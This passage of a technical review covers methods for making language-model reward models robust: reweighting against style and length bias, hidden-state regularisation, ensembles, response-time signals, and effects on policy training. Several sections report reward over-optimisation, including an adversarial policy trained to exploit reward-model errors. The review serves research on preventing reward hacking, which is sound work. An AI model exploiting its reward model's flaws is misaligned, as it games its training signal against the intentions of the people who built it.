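With three targets, Hard accuracy rose about as much as Easy accuracy fell. Normal accuracy, which measures judgement when the styles match, fell by 1.5 points. It should have risen if the model had become better at recognising correct answers, so the main effect was to weaken the model's preference for style.

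The results differ by subject. The table shows accuracy before and after reweighting with three targets.

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

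On chat, reweighting raised average accuracy over the three splits from 64.5% to 68.6%. Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal, so the model no longer favoured the richer style on average. Both were still about 9 points below Normal, which suggests that style differences still swayed individual judgements, sometimes towards the richer style and sometimes against it. On code, reweighting had almost no effect. Normal accuracy on code was close to chance, so the model had little ability to judge code, and reducing its style bias could not have helped much.

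The last row shows the largest side effect, a fall in performance on questions such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the fall and kept the gain on Hard. The longer responses in these pairs were better for reasons other than length, so weakening the length cue also removed useful information.

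The researchers also weighted pairs by length alone, to test whether a simple length penalty would work as well. In a single run, Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, so the model now preferred the plainer style. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points with the susceptibility weights in the same run.

This was a harsh version of a length correction. The researchers' formula reversed a pair's label if the chosen response's lead in length was more than about 0.4 standard deviations above average, except in extreme cases. It probably reversed many correct labels. The test shows that susceptibility weights do more than penalise length, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler length correction might have come closer to matching them.

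RewardBench 2 is the better test of judgement because the researchers did not use its losses to calculate the weights. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 with fifteen, even though the fifteen-target version had the best average on RM-Bench. Some of that version's improvement may therefore be specific to RM-Bench. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their targets, so accuracy could fall more on a completely new test.

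The experiment is still good evidence of where the bias comes from. Skywork's collection includes 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias. In one pair, the prompt is a request for a way to reduce water pollution, and a single relevant sentence is preferred to a long, formatted answer about air pollution. The estimates implied that giving the OffsetBias pairs more weight would reduce the loss on Hard chat comparisons nearly three times as much as giving more weight to an average pair.

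The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 points on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The bias therefore depends on both the data and how a model family responds to it. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, although the results could be reused for other Gemma 2 models.

SteerRM takes much less compute. It suppresses internal features linked to Markdown formatting in a finished reward model, without retraining. Wang and colleagues report that its largest gain on Hard in the main tests was 10.3 points, with losses of 5.5 on Easy and 0.2 on Normal. This is again mostly a reduction in bias.

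### Larger curated collections

Large curated datasets have improved reward models' judgement as well as reducing their bias. The V2 successor to Skywork's first reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate on all three RM-Bench splits, so it didn't simply replace one style preference with another.

The V2 training set is about 340 times the size of the collection that Wang and colleagues reweighted. People and models together selected its pairs from a pool of 40 million. Because size and selection both changed, these scores don't show how much of the gain came from removing misleading cues. Some of the gain could also come from training material that resembles the benchmark.

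As in the Qwen3 family, the benefit depends heavily on the size of the language model. Wang and colleagues reproduce scores for three V2 models based on Llama:

| Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| 3 billion | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% |
| 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The smallest model still scores 33.5 points lower on Hard than on Easy. It is worse at judging correctness when the styles match, so it probably relies more on style. Curated data can make style a less reliable cue, but the model also needs to be able to recognise correctness.

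### Protecting pretrained features

Because the scoring layer starts with random weights, early updates may distort the language model's internal representations. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the layer that predicts words and training it alongside the scoring layer. Both use the same internal representations, and the loss becomes

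(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

where α sets the balance. In the simplest version, the second term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the chosen response. It therefore has to keep representations that are useful for writing text as well as ones that separate chosen from rejected responses.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, and tested them on held-out pairs and two other datasets. Each cell gives accuracy with the smaller training set, then the larger one.

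| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model unchanged, only the scoring head trained | 63.9% / 63.8% | 68.6% / 66.4% | 68.2% / 69.5% |
| Standard training | 68.8% / 72.1% | 70.3% / 73.4% | 69.1% / 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% / 72.8% | 72.2% / 76.8% | 71.1% / 73.7% |
| With text-generation loss | 71.5% / 73.2% | 78.7% / 79.8% | 73.0% / 73.4% |

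With 40,000 pairs, standard training raised accuracy on Unified-Feedback by 4.9 points compared with leaving the language model unchanged, but by only 1.7 and 0.9 points on the two unfamiliar datasets. Most of the gain was therefore specific to Unified-Feedback. Adding the text-generation loss raised accuracy by a further 2.7 points on Unified-Feedback and by a further 8.4 and 3.9 points on the unfamiliar datasets.

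Protecting the features also improved transfer more than collecting ten times as many pairs from the same source. A reward model trained with the text-generation loss on 40,000 pairs beat the standard one trained on 400,000 on both unfamiliar datasets, though not on Unified-Feedback. This suggests that a shortage of training pairs isn't the only problem.

The method helped less on difficult chat comparisons. With the larger training set, it raised the Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench's Chat-Hard section from 38.0% to 42.1%, still below chance. A reward model that preserves useful features can still give too much weight to misleading ones.

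Gains were larger on reasoning, where a reward model based on Mistral 7B improved from 57.9% to 78.6% with 40,000 pairs, but penalising overconfident predictions alone raised the score to 79.7%. These scores are hard to interpret because the audit by Wu and colleagues found that the correct and incorrect mathematics solutions in RewardBench have different formats. A method could change which format the model scores higher without making it much better at mathematics.

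Le and colleagues protect the representations more directly. During training, they run the same responses through an unchanged copy of the language model and add a penalty:

λ × average squared difference between the two models' representations

The penalty applies only to response tokens, normally at the last layer. Developers discard the copy after training. In one experiment, the method increased training time by about 14% but did not increase the compute needed to run the reward model.

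The weak-to-strong experiments also tested simpler ways to limit changes to the model. The table shows how much more accurate each Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was than its teacher, in percentage points.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Stop early, using held-out source pairs | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Train fewer added weights | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
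| Average with the original weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Penalise changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalise changes to the representations | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method that limited how much the model changed during training improved transfer to both targets, which supports the idea that ordinary training moves the model too far towards its source data. Limiting changes to the representations gave the best overall balance, although limiting changes to the weights worked better on UltraFeedback. The weakest penalty tested gave the best results, so some change to the representations is useful.

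The same penalty sometimes made transfer worse. For the Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful, it cut the gain on HelpSteer3 from 4.59 points to 2.08. It also caused the Qwen student's poor result on Anthropic Helpful after training on HelpSteer3, since the plain student scored only 0.04 points below its teacher there. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't prevent that loss.

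In Le and colleagues' results, the penalty reduced the students' average shortfall on unfamiliar targets, relative to strong models trained on the target's own labels, from 6.37 points to 5.45. Training on the wrong source accounts for 5.22 points of the shortfall. The penalty therefore removed most of the extra loss caused by the weak teacher's labels, but left the students no better than models trained on accurate labels from the wrong source. A reward model can't learn which labelling standard applies to a new target just by preserving its pretrained features.

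### Averaging several reward models

If the training data don't fully determine the reward, separately trained reward models may make different mistakes. Averaging their scores should cancel some of these mistakes, but not those that all the models share.

The ensemble in Yang and colleagues' experiment fits this account. With 400,000 training pairs, combining three models added 0.7 points on the source data but 3.4 and 2.5 points on the unfamiliar datasets. With 40,000 pairs, it added only 1.9 and 2.0 points there, much less than the text-generation loss did, despite requiring three reward models. Much of the error was therefore shared by all three models.

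Disagreement between reward models can also be a warning sign, but mainly in extreme cases. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic test, disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with true quality on ordinary responses, compared with −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. The stronger correlation is partly a result of the test's design, because the policy had learned to maximise a measure of disagreement that included a low score from the second model. Even so, the near-zero correlation on ordinary responses suggests that penalising every small disagreement during policy training would mostly add noise.

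### Adapting to new preferences

None of these methods can satisfy groups that rank the same responses differently. The reward model in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* adapts to a new group using examples of that group's preferences, without changing its weights.

The researchers prove that, for a simplified one-layer transformer, preference labels alone can leave a permanent error, however many examples the model sees. They describe this as a basic limit on what can be learned from such labels, but the proof depends on the transformer combining the examples linearly. Ordinary logistic regression on the same labels would eventually recover a linear reward if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons are varied enough, so the error in the theorem comes from the transformer's limited way of using the labels rather than a lack of information in them.

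The proposed solution is to record how long people take to decide, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Under a standard model of decision-making, with labels of +1 and −1 and time in suitable units,

reward difference = ½ × average label / average response time

A reward difference of 6 gives a 99.8% preference for the better response, and a difference of 8 gives 99.97%. Distinguishing the two differences from labels alone would take many labels, but the average response time falls by about a quarter, from 0.083 to 0.062. Response times therefore restore some of the information that labels lose when the reward difference is large.

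In simulations, a small GPT-2 model trained on labels alone scored 92.5% on familiar kinds of preference and 69.4% on unfamiliar ones. Adding response times raised accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds to 87.5% and lowered it on the familiar kinds to 90.5%. On real food choices by 42 people, with 16 example choices available at test time, adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar participants from 63.1% to 70.5%.

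These results support the idea that some transfer failures come from missing information about the person judging. They don't yet show that the method works for language-model responses. People choosing between foods can decide quickly, but someone comparing two long answers may spend most of the time reading. The length of the answers could then make the timing data misleading.

### Reasoning before scoring

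In the best-of-n comparison from the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, writing out reasoning before scoring added more points on unfamiliar MATH problems than on familiar GSM8K ones, partly because there were more errors to correct on MATH. Reasoning removed about 27% of the errors on GSM8K but only 9% on MATH, so it closed little of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems. MATH problems are also harder, so the comparison doesn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

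### Gains in the final policy

Improving a reward model's accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee a better policy, as the story-writing experiment with reasoning reward models showed. The other remedies have mostly improved the policy when tested, though under limited conditions.

RRM raised RewardBench accuracy by only 3.5 points, but it improved policies more. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used DPO to train one policy with the standard reward model and another with RRM. The RRM policy scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, which tests the responses a policy writes, compared with 7.27 for the standard policy. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.49%, compared with 33.46%. A reward model that favours a cue can affect many of the preferences used to train a policy, so a small change in benchmark accuracy may understate the benefit of weakening that bias.

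Yang and colleagues tested their text-generation loss with a gold reward model. When choosing among up to 405 candidates per prompt, the standard 7-billion-parameter reward model selected responses with an average gold score of 0.5, while the one trained with the extra loss reached 1.5. During reinforcement learning, gold scores soon fell when the standard reward models were used but kept rising with those trained with the extra loss. The advantage remained when they reversed a quarter of the training labels.

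The gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, which also supplied the prompts and responses for the other reward models. The experiment therefore shows less over-optimisation on new responses to similar prompts, but it does not show robustness to a new labelling standard. The ensembles also helped, but less than the text-generation loss did. They helped most when each response received the lowest of the three scores. Bukharin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which ensembles delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

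Bukharin and colleagues could continue reinforcement learning for three times as many steps without signs of over-optimisation when they used their adversarially trained reward models. This is better evidence than the failed attacks, because here an ordinary policy was trained to get high scores. It also suggests that the adversarial policy had found errors that ordinary training would eventually have exploited.

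*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) trains the reward model from the start to produce policies that match people's preferences. In each round, a policy learns from example responses in one subject, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Jia then adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy assigns higher probability to the responses people preferred in that subject. After many rounds on different subjects, the reward model helps train a policy on a new subject. This requires example responses from the new subject but no preference labels.

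Jia tested this on 18 subjects from the SHP collection, holding out three at a time. On average, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the human-preferred ones 66.9% of the time. The figure was 55.1% for policies that only imitated example responses and 60.3% for policies trained by PPO against a standard reward model, with examples from the new subject. The new method scored highest in all 18 subjects, but each update to the reward model required 50 to 200 steps of policy training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because Jia's policies learned from weighted examples while those using the standard reward model learned by PPO.
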